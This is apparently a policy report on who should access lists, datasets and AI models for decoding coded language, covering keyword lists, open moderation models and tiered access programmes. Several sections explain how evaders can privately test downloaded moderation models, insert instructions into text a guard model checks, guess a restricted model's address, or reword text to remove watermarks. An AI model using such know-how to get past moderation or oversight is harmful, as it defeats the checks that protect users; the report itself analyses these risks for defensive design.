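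Appeals can't reveal a model's errors on posts whose writers never complain. Outside auditors would also need explanations for a sample of those posts, including some the model allowed, so the platform would have to generate and store explanations that most users never see.

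## Restricting code lists, datasets and model weights

Output restrictions stop working once somebody has a copy of the model. Nobody can recall a copied code list or dataset either, so the owner has to decide who may have it before sharing it. Two groups working on child protection and counter-terrorism share the coded language they collect only with members, while the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the Anti-Defamation League post theirs online for anyone to read.

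### Lists for members only

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images and videos of child sexual abuse, keeps a list of the words and codes that offenders use to find and share this material. IWF offers this Keywords List only to licensed members, including search engines, social networks, gaming companies and payment services. They use it to moderate chat, filter search results and flag suspicious files. IWF updates the list every month, and its analysts check that each term returns criminal content.

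In April 2020, IWF (2020) announced that it was adding 3,681 terms to the 450 or so already on its keywords list. Its 13 analysts had found them by reading chat logs and forum conversations. They were not allowed to ask offenders for information or tempt them into disclosing it. Some of the terms are ordinary words that count only in combination with another word on the list. IWF's *Keywords list* puts the total at 5,247 by December 2020. Much of the growth came from one funded research project, so IWF had probably been missing most of the codes in use.

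The security company Sophos says the charity keeps the list secret because it "doesn't want to show its cards to the predators". It seems at least as important that a published list would help people who don't yet know the codes find criminal material, since analysts have confirmed that every term leads to it.

IWF's *URL blocking FAQs* sets out the terms for a related list of web pages that show or advertise abuse. Companies may not publish, sell, lend or pass on that list, and must make sure employees who use it follow the same rules. Police forces and partner hotlines in other countries can also get it. The licence for the Keywords List may well be similar, but the charity publicly states only that the list is for licensed members.

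A keyword list shared with many companies is hard to keep secret. More than 200 members used the IWF's services in 2025, according to its *Our Dynamic Lists*. Suppose that 200 of them hold the list and that each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A leak would expose the terms already on the list but not those that analysts add later, so monthly updates limit the damage.

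People can also learn something about the list without seeing it. The moderation company Hive has built the keywords into its standard text filter for all customers, as its *Protecting Children’s Online Safety with Internet Watch Foundation* describes. This protects many platforms that are not members, but a customer could also test whether a particular term triggers the filter, if they guessed the term first.

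The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and other technology companies fund, runs a members-only database too. The database contains hashes rather than code words. Software calculates these numbers from pictures, videos, documents and web addresses linked to terrorism. Members add hashes with labels, check their own platforms for matches, and can record that they disagree with a label. Each company decides what to do about a match.

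GIFCT's *FAQs* says that governments have no access to the database and that nobody can practically turn a hash back into the original content. Members who misuse GIFCT's tools risk a temporary or permanent ban, expulsion, or legal action for breaking their confidentiality agreement, according to its code of ethics (GIFCT, 2022). These penalties should deter companies fairly well, since companies have reputations and contracts to lose. GIFCT admitted seven new members in 2025, including Anthropic, TikTok and Roblox, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

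Sharing hashes would protect a list of code words much less well than it protects videos. There are too many possible videos for anyone to try them all, but a dictionary of 100,000 words yields only 10 billion two-word phrases. A single graphics card can calculate billions of common cryptographic hashes per second, so someone with the hashed list could recover most of the words and short phrases almost immediately. A cryptographic hash also changes completely if one letter changes, so the list would miss altered spellings. Members would also get no explanation of what a term means.

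Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find because neither outside researchers nor users whose posts match a secret list can point out wrong entries. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* reports that a working group proposed changes to make the database more transparent and accurate, and that GIFCT planned to make them during 2025. A secret list of code words would need outside checks even more, because a word's meaning depends more on context than a known terrorist video's does.

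### Lists that anyone can read

The DEA put *Slang Terms and Code Words* (2018), a reference guide for police officers, on its public website. The guide lists hundreds of names for drugs, quantities, weapons and places, with a warning that the vocabulary changes too fast for any edition to stay complete. In 2021 the agency published a short guide to drug emoji for parents and teachers, which cautions that an emoji alone doesn't indicate a crime.

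The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and a list available to all of them, as well as to parents and teachers, would not stay secret for long. Exposing drug slang also does less harm, since sellers keep using familiar words so that buyers can find them.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) has kept a public database of hate symbols since 2000 to help police, teachers and ordinary users recognise them. It also publishes explanations of individual phrases. ADL's *Coded Hate* warns that most such phrases are harmless in many contexts, and that nobody should treat one as hateful without a clear connection to extremism. Unlike a moderator, a keyword filter built from the same page can't check for that connection.

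Public attention can also turn a harmless sign into a code. In 2017, 4chan users started a hoax claiming that the "OK" hand gesture stood for white power, hoping to fool journalists and campaigners. Some white supremacists then adopted the gesture sincerely, and the ADL added it to its database in 2019, noting that most people still use it to mean "OK". Anyone who runs an open list therefore needs evidence that a code is really in use before adding it. Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary takes suggestions from the public, so it could also spread a hoax.

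### When publication warns the people who use a code

Publishing a list of known codes helps defenders far more than offenders in one respect, because new moderators, parents and small platforms may learn a lot from it, while people who already use the codes learn very little.

But a list also shows a group which of its codes outsiders have noticed, and the group may then switch to new ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that in-group members have little reason to help researchers check a glossary, because that would make their dog whistles less useful.

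A rough calculation shows how these effects compare. Let s be the share of a group's messages that pass through platforms with the list, and d the number of days before the group replaces the code. If the platforms catch every use, the list provides

s × d

days' worth of full protection. Suppose a private list covers half the messages and the code lasts 200 days, which gives 100 days of protection. Publishing the list might raise the coverage to 90% but make the group switch after 60 days, which gives only 54. For an old drug term that lasts another 1,000 days either way, publishing raises the figure from 500 to 900. With these coverage figures, publishing is better as long as the code keeps at least 56% of its lifetime (0.5 divided by 0.9).

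The numbers are invented, but they give some reason to keep private the codes of small closed groups, which can switch quickly, and to publish the words that strangers need to find each other. Forcing a switch also has some benefit for defenders, since some members won't learn the new code. The calculation also leaves out newcomers who learn a code from the list, and for the IWF's keywords that risk is reason enough not to publish.

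Removing posts also warns a group that its code words are known, because members whose posts keep disappearing can work out which word is responsible without seeing the list. Keeping the list secret is therefore most useful to people who watch without intervening, such as police officers following a conversation, and less useful to a platform that removes every match immediately.

Old codes are safer to publish than new ones. An organisation could share new terms with moderators immediately and release them to everyone after the group using them has switched to others. The delayed list would be little use for blocking current messages, but researchers could still use it to train and test models.

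### What researchers release

Researchers who study coded language face the same choice with their data. Fillies and colleagues withhold the altered sentences, prompts and code from their study of algospeak. To get access, applicants must have a documented project in safety, governance or harm reduction and accept conditions on how they handle the data. But the paper includes a table that estimates, for each model and type of alteration, how much change it took for detection to fall to half. Someone trying to evade moderation could also easily write similar sentences. The restriction may therefore keep little useful information from evaders, while other researchers have to ask permission to check the results.

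Mendelsohn and colleagues published their "living glossary" of dog whistles as a website. Many of its entries came from newspapers, academic work and public wikis, so most of the meanings were already public. The researchers were more worried about software that detects or predicts dog whistles. Authoritarian governments could use it against people who write in code to avoid censorship, and some minorities use coded language for their own safety.

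Kruk and colleagues also used the open glossary to build their collection of coded examples, which anyone can download. They released about seven million unsorted passages containing terms from the glossary as well, so that others could extend the collection. A members-only glossary would have made this work harder. Kruk and colleagues acknowledge that both resources can go out of date, which makes them less useful to moderators and evaders alike.

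Firoozfar and colleagues published their code and part of their data, but their agreement with TikTok prevented them from sharing its posts, which made up most of their English sample. For safety, they used mostly well-known examples and described the most sensitive decodings only in general terms. They accept that detailed decodings help detection research but could also make evasion easier.

DarkBERT, a 2023 language model from the South Korean security company S2W and the university KAIST, shows how researchers can restrict a model as well as a dataset. Its developers trained it on about six million pages from the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymity software and where many illegal markets operate. Like de Kock and colleagues' detector, it is a small model that fills in hidden words. In one test, it did better than a general model at suggesting words related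 to a drug name, which is useful for spotting slang.

S2W offered DarkBERT for academic research to people who applied with an institutional email address and explained what they wanted it for. The researchers had also replaced identifying details in the training text, such as email addresses, so that the model couldn't learn them. Replacing those details still protects them if the model leaks. The email check is weaker. In 2023 Daniel Kelley, a researcher at the security company SlashNext, said criminals could buy access to a university address for about three dollars. By then an anonymous seller was advertising a criminal chatbot under the name DarkBERT, though the seller may have lied about using the real model.

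### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to withhold scientific details concerned H5N1 bird flu. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the work. Under the recommendation, scientists with a legitimate need would get those details separately.

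Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay, partly because building one would take too long. At the end of March the American board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its advice, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board concluded that the revised papers contained no information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, so the details stayed out of print for about half a year after the first recommendation.

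Restricted access is therefore hard to improvise once the work is finished. The IWF and GIFCT have an advantage because they already have members, contracts and secure channels. Their material also goes out of date, unlike a virus's mutations. A six-month delay made little difference to how dangerous the flu papers were, but a group that changes its codes often may have abandoned most of a list in that time.

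### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short opening. It published the smallest of the four versions when it announced the model in February, the second in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. It had withheld the largest because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. During the delay, a few research groups studied the larger versions under legal agreements.

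In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But one of its partners, a counter-terrorism centre at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for particular ideologies. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. The delay gave researchers time to learn these things before the release. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm, since people could already misuse the smaller versions and apparently seldom did.

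In August 2019 two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size as the withheld one. They said it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. Withholding a model protects the public only until somebody else can make a similar one, and how long that takes depends on the price of computing and whether the training text is available.

The training text matters most in deciding whether to withhold a model that reads coded language. A person with an open-weights model and a public forum's posts can train a similar model in days, so withholding one trained on those posts achieves little. Outsiders can't do the same with grooming conversations that only the police hold, so withholding a model trained on those could work for as long as the logs stay private. The owner would have to protect the weights as carefully as the logs, because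 models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, and anyone who downloaded the model could then see victims' messages.

### Moderation models that anyone can download

Several companies publish the weights of models built for moderation. Meta introduced Llama Guard in December 2023. It checks text against a set of harm categories and returns "safe" or "unsafe", with the category if it finds a violation. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes in October 2025. These models take a message and the platform's own written rule, reason about whether the message breaks it, and return a verdict. The smaller one runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

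A small platform gains a lot from a model it can run itself. It can moderate without sending its users' private messages to another company, and a supplier can't withdraw the model or change it overnight. The platform can also test the model on its own community's dialect and fine-tune it to reduce errors. An auditor can run the same copy on a disputed post months later and see the same kind of reasoning, which often isn't possible with a hosted model that a company keeps updating.

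Evaders can download the model too. They can then test as many wordings as they like without anyone slowing them down, logging their queries or closing their accounts. With gpt-oss-safeguard they can also read the model's reasoning, even if the platform doesn't show it to users.

How much private testing helps an evader depends on how closely the private copy resembles the platform's detector. In Jian and colleagues' experiment, about half of the posts rewritten to get past one model also got past another with their meaning intact. Suppose that an untested wording has a 5% chance of passing the live platform and a privately tested one has a 50% chance. If attempts are independent, private testing cuts the average number of posts needed for one success from 20 to two. The platform then has one failed attempt to learn from instead of 19, and the evader is much less likely to lose an account.

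A platform can widen the gap by fine-tuning the model on its own data, keeping its exact rule and threshold private, and adding a second detector that it doesn't name. Large platforms have the resources to do this. Small platforms most need a free model, but those that run the published version unchanged are the easiest to test against. They may have to rely more on signs that people can't predict from a private copy of the model, such as complaints and sudden bursts of new accounts.

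Companies that publish moderation models discuss misuse, but mostly kinds other than private testing by evaders. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama Guard warns that people may be able to get round the model by putting instructions in the text it checks, and that someone using it as a chatbot could get unsafe text because Meta hadn't given it safety training for conversation. This matters for coded language because it confirms that a published detector can still generate text. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard says that the company trained the models without additional biological or cybersecurity data, and concludes that its earlier worst-case tests of the underlying gpt-oss models still apply. OpenAI's announcement named two main limitations, neither of which concerns private testing by evaders: a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate, and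 the models are slow and expensive to run on every message.

OpenAI's argument about biology suggests a sensible test for coded language. A developer can compare a moderation model with the open model it was built from, and measure how much better it has become at using existing codes, coining new ones and helping people evade other detectors. If the difference is small, publishing the weights adds little to what anyone can already download, although it makes that detector easier to test against. The difference is probably small for general moderation models, which learn to apply written rules and don't need large amounts of criminal chat. It would probably be large for a model trained on private grooming logs, and a developer who discovered this only after publishing the weights could not recall the copies.

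## Access tiers for hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can give different users different abilities and later revoke them. Access tiering means basing those decisions on who the users are and what they have shown about themselves. AI companies already do this for cybersecurity and biology, where a few specialists need help that could be disastrous if misused. The need to understand slang is much more common, so access tiers for it would have to work differently.

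### The steps of a tiered scheme

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, is an example of tiered access. Anthropic's models normally block some security work, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, but approved users face fewer of these blocks.

A user first applies and proves who they are. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number.

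The company also checks the applicant's purpose, because identity is weak evidence of intent. Every applicant describes their security work, and those who want to run simulated attacks must show that they do this work. An established testing firm can point to a professional accreditation. A smaller one needs at least a year of registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Applicants also vouch for their own security measures, which at the higher tiers include background checks on staff.

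Approval allows the model to help with more tasks, usually only for the people an administrator selects. Anthropic advises organisations to reserve the highest level of access for the small group whose work is still blocked without it. Some activities, such as extortion and election interference, are forbidden at every tier.

Participants must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Auditors can compare this data with the purpose the user declared. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

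### Tiers in cybersecurity

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June these organisations had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 more from over 15 countries. Anthropic chose them largely for the importance of their software, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

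OpenAI gave access to individuals as well as companies from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme, now called Daybreak, had thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including police forces, by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The table compares the tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI offered in late 2026.

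| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each, reviewed with the US government | Authorised tests on critical systems such as power grids |
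| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, and access to specialised cyber models |

Members of Project Glasswing moved into Anthropic's Specialized tier in October.

How much an access tier protects the public depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of publicly available ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

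The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, serious flaws recorded in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. By June some open-source models were finding bugs at a similar level, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

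Anthropic later divided access in roughly the same way. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* introduces one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and may look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. This is a useful precedent for coded language because the company gave everyone the ability that mostly helps defenders and restricted the one that attackers need next.

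### What has gone wrong

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, they were a handful of people in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for a contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed the model's web address. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign of damage to its core systems. Careful vetting of the partners did not prevent the access, because the weak point was a supplier's environment.

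Identity checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual users of Daybreak Blue and asked them to apply again. It apologised for the disruption but did not say how many users were affected. OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government then lifted the order, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. A platform that relied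 on one of these models for moderation would have needed a substitute during those weeks.

### Tiers in biology

Biology schemes rely more heavily on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to have a research purpose that fits its mission. The organisation must also do part of the auditing, by naming somebody to watch for misuse by its own staff and reporting any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. A researcher without an institution would struggle to meet such requirements, even with a good purpose.

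A separate scheme covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model. OpenAI requires research with a clear public benefit, proper oversight and secure access limited to approved users (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The scheme opened to American companies in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Laboratories at US universities have their own route (*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). OpenAI names customers such as Amgen and Moderna but gives no total. Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, had enrolled only its first participants when the company introduced Mythos 5.1.

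Access tiers burden legitimate users outside the scheme. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Companies can justify that friction in biology by pointing to the possibility of a pandemic, but that argument doesn't apply to drug advertisements.

### Why slang is a different case

A very large number of people have a good reason to read coded language, including moderators, teachers, parents, youth workers and charity staff. Even in cybersecurity, Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, far more than were admitted to Project Glasswing.

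Larger schemes let in more misusers. Suppose 1% of applicants intend harm, and the checks stop 90% of them but wrongly reject 2% of honest applicants. A cyber scheme with 2,000 applicants would admit two misusers and reject about 40 honest people, while a moderation scheme with 100,000 applicants would admit 100 and reject 1,980. If each review took half an hour, the larger scheme would need 50,000 hours of staff time. Anthropic's reviews for its Red Team tier are already running late because of high demand.

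The harm from each mistake is usually much smaller, though. A hundred more people looking up "snow" poses little danger, and less than one person copying an unpublished glossary, because dictionaries already include the slang meaning.

Ordinary models can already decode much public slang, so restricting that ability would inconvenience teachers and hardly slow down anyone trying to evade moderation. Access tiers make sense only for what ordinary models can't supply: knowledge from private messages, unpublished glossaries, or a platform's real-time moderation decisions, and help with writing coded language without refusals.

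### A possible three-tier scheme

A company could leave basic decoding open and reserve its checks for those other abilities. This is a sketch, and nobody has tested it.

| Tier | Who it is for | What the model does | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone with an account | Explains a phrase the user supplies, from public knowledge | Limits on queries, especially on close variants of one message |
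| Moderator | People who run or moderate a service, and charities | Classifies messages in bulk, and explains them with help from an unpublished glossary | Proof that the applicant does this work, and retained records |
| Specialist | Named staff in child protection, police work or detector testing | Either decodes with a model trained on private messages or writes test messages | A stated project, strong account security, outside audit and an expiry date |

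The two Specialist abilities should be granted separately. An investigator reading a suspect's chats doesn't need the model to write new ones, and an engineer testing a drug detector doesn't need anything learned from grooming conversations. In the Moderator tier, the software would look up only the glossary entries relevant to the message, so that no one could download the whole glossary at once.

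**A large platform** with 3,000 reviewers would apply once, as a company. Its reviewers would see the model's verdict and explanation inside their usual software but couldn't type requests to the model. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for cybersecurity products. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output, such as a patch, and can't direct the model. Perhaps 20 engineers would get the Specialist grant to write test messages, which the platform would keep in a closed testing system.

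Two volunteers with no registered company might run a small forum for people recovering from eating disorders. They could use the Open tier at once and apply for the Moderator tier by placing a code from the model's owner on their site to prove they control it. An evader could set up a forum just to pass this check, so the owner might also ask for a year of genuine activity and give new users of the tier a low query limit at first. If the volunteers found this too much work, they could use a moderation company that has Moderator access and shares only its verdicts with them.

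A police force shouldn't get Specialist access for all its officers just because it is the police. Its child-protection unit would apply for named officers, state which offences they were investigating and provide written approval from a senior officer outside the unit. Those officers could then use the restricted model to decode grooming chats until the project ended. Running the model on posts about a demonstration would fall outside the approved purpose, and an auditor with access to the records could detect it.

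Anonymous users get the Open tier. A teacher who pastes in a pupil's message learns what it might mean and how uncertain that reading is. A drug seller who pastes in an advertisement gets the same kind of answer, which may help a little but doesn't reveal whether a particular platform would block the advertisement. The service stops answering after the seller submits several close variants, though the seller can then open another account or download a model.

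### Small platforms and stolen accounts

Small platforms could lose out even under a generous scheme, because paperwork takes time and strong security costs money. The cyber programmes partly allow for this. Individuals can apply to Anthropic's Defense tier, which aims to answer within two days. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for groups such as water utilities, local governments and charities. A moderation scheme could offer similar help at much lower cost.

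Regional limits on access may be a harder problem than cost. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to certain US organisations. Moderation already works worst in languages that the big companies neglect. A scheme that began with American applicants would reach those languages last, which is another reason to keep ordinary decoding in the Open tier.

People may also steal accounts or lend them out. Individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme must now sign in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't stop a member from willingly running queries for a friend. OpenAI's rules forbid sharing or selling access, and records may reveal it afterwards, for example if one moderator's account suddenly tests 200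 wordings of the same advertisement.

Moderation is especially vulnerable here because many platforms outsource it to contractors, which often have high staff turnover. The person who let outsiders into Mythos Preview was also a contractor. If reviewers can see only verdicts on messages already in their queue, they have much less to steal or lend.

### Substitution by open-weights models

Someone who is refused access to a hosted model can download another one. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. If a restricted cyber model is only months ahead of others, restricting access mainly gives defenders time to repair flaws in their software, and those flaws will stay fixed after similar models are released.

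That head start helps less in moderation. If moderators get a better decoder six months before evaders do, they can catch more messages in that time, but the evaders can then change their code. The advantage lasts longer only if the model was trained on private messages.

Strict tiers could even reduce oversight. Honest moderators who tire of waiting for approval may also switch to downloaded models, and no company keeps records of how people use those. The Open tier therefore has to be good enough that most people don't want to switch.

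### When the approved user is the danger

Identity checks can confirm that an applicant is a police force or a ministry, but not that it will respect people's rights. A state can also make almost any purpose lawful by passing a law. Mendelsohn and colleagues saw this danger in dog-whistle detectors.

The Chinese authorities censor discussion of 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. Internet users began writing "May 35th" for the date, and censors then blocked that too. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset with 133,000 examples for a system that used a language model to flag sensitive Chinese posts. The system prioritised political satire, and one example contained an old saying about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which hints at what happens to a fallen leader's followers. A language model can recognise that hint, which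 a keyword list would struggle to catch.

Access tiers would have limited effect on such a state. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to help build a tool for monitoring Western social media for protests about human rights in China. The tool itself appeared to run on another company's model, so OpenAI could stop helping with the programming but couldn't shut the tool down.

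A hosted model's owner can at least avoid becoming the supplier. It could judge public bodies by their record and the independence of their country's courts, as well as by their legal authority. It could also refuse requests to identify members of an ethnic, religious or political group, and limit how many people's messages one project may cover. Some of these decisions would be political, and a company would be making them about elected governments as well as dictatorships. Refusing every police force would avoid the problem, but it would also deny help to the children the Australian prototype is meant to help.

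Audit is the more practical safeguard, though it conflicts with privacy. A police force, for example, may be unable to let an AI company store victims' messages. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers keep such records in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. That suits a bank worried about trade secrets, but it would leave a police force suspected of watching dissidents to review its own records. An independent body, such as a court or a data-protection authority, would have to do that review instead.

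Approved users could harm minorities without meaning to. When a detector mistakes a minority's everyday speech for criminal or extremist code, an approved user may trust the result because it came from a restricted, official tool. Auditors should therefore check whose messages the model flags and how often humans overrule it.

### What the law requires and permits

British law already has a form of authorised testing, but for images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, but people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence.

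Under a separate provision for safety testing, ministers may permit chosen organisations to hold these image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what they can do, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government intended it for technology companies and child-safety charities that would check models before release, BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, extended the proposal to extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. The reason, according to a memorandum published by UK Parliament, is that developers who can't test their models don't know when the safeguards fail.

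The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The official online text marks the image-generator offence as not yet in force. A model that explains coded messages to moderators doesn't create images, so it doesn't need such permission anyway. The Act is still a helpful precedent because it lets the state decide who may test a dangerous tool and for what purpose, whereas the cyber schemes leave that choice mainly to companies.

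The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, neither requires nor forbids access tiers for moderation models, but it does use vetted status in other ways. National regulators can name expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must handle first, and can approve researchers to receive data from the largest platforms. A platform can reserve its full glossary for specialists, but when it removes a post, it must normally give the user a statement of reasons that includes the facts behind the decision and whether automated systems played a part.

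Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The accompanying code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as an option. The risks it singles out include cyberattacks and biological weapons but not coded language, so a developer may use tiers for coded language but will rarely have to. A system that police use to profile individuals during an investigation generally counts as high-risk, which will require record-keeping and human oversight once those duties apply. A tool that only explains a phrase may well fall outside that category.

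The EU's AI Act requires Anthropic to provide a way to tell whether a text probably carries the hidden watermark in its newer models' writing. Anthropic has opened its detection tool first to eligible bodies, including regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools, and plans to widen access over time. The same list would be a reasonable starting point for the Moderator tier, since anyone with unlimited use of a watermark detector could keep rewording a text until the watermark disappeared.
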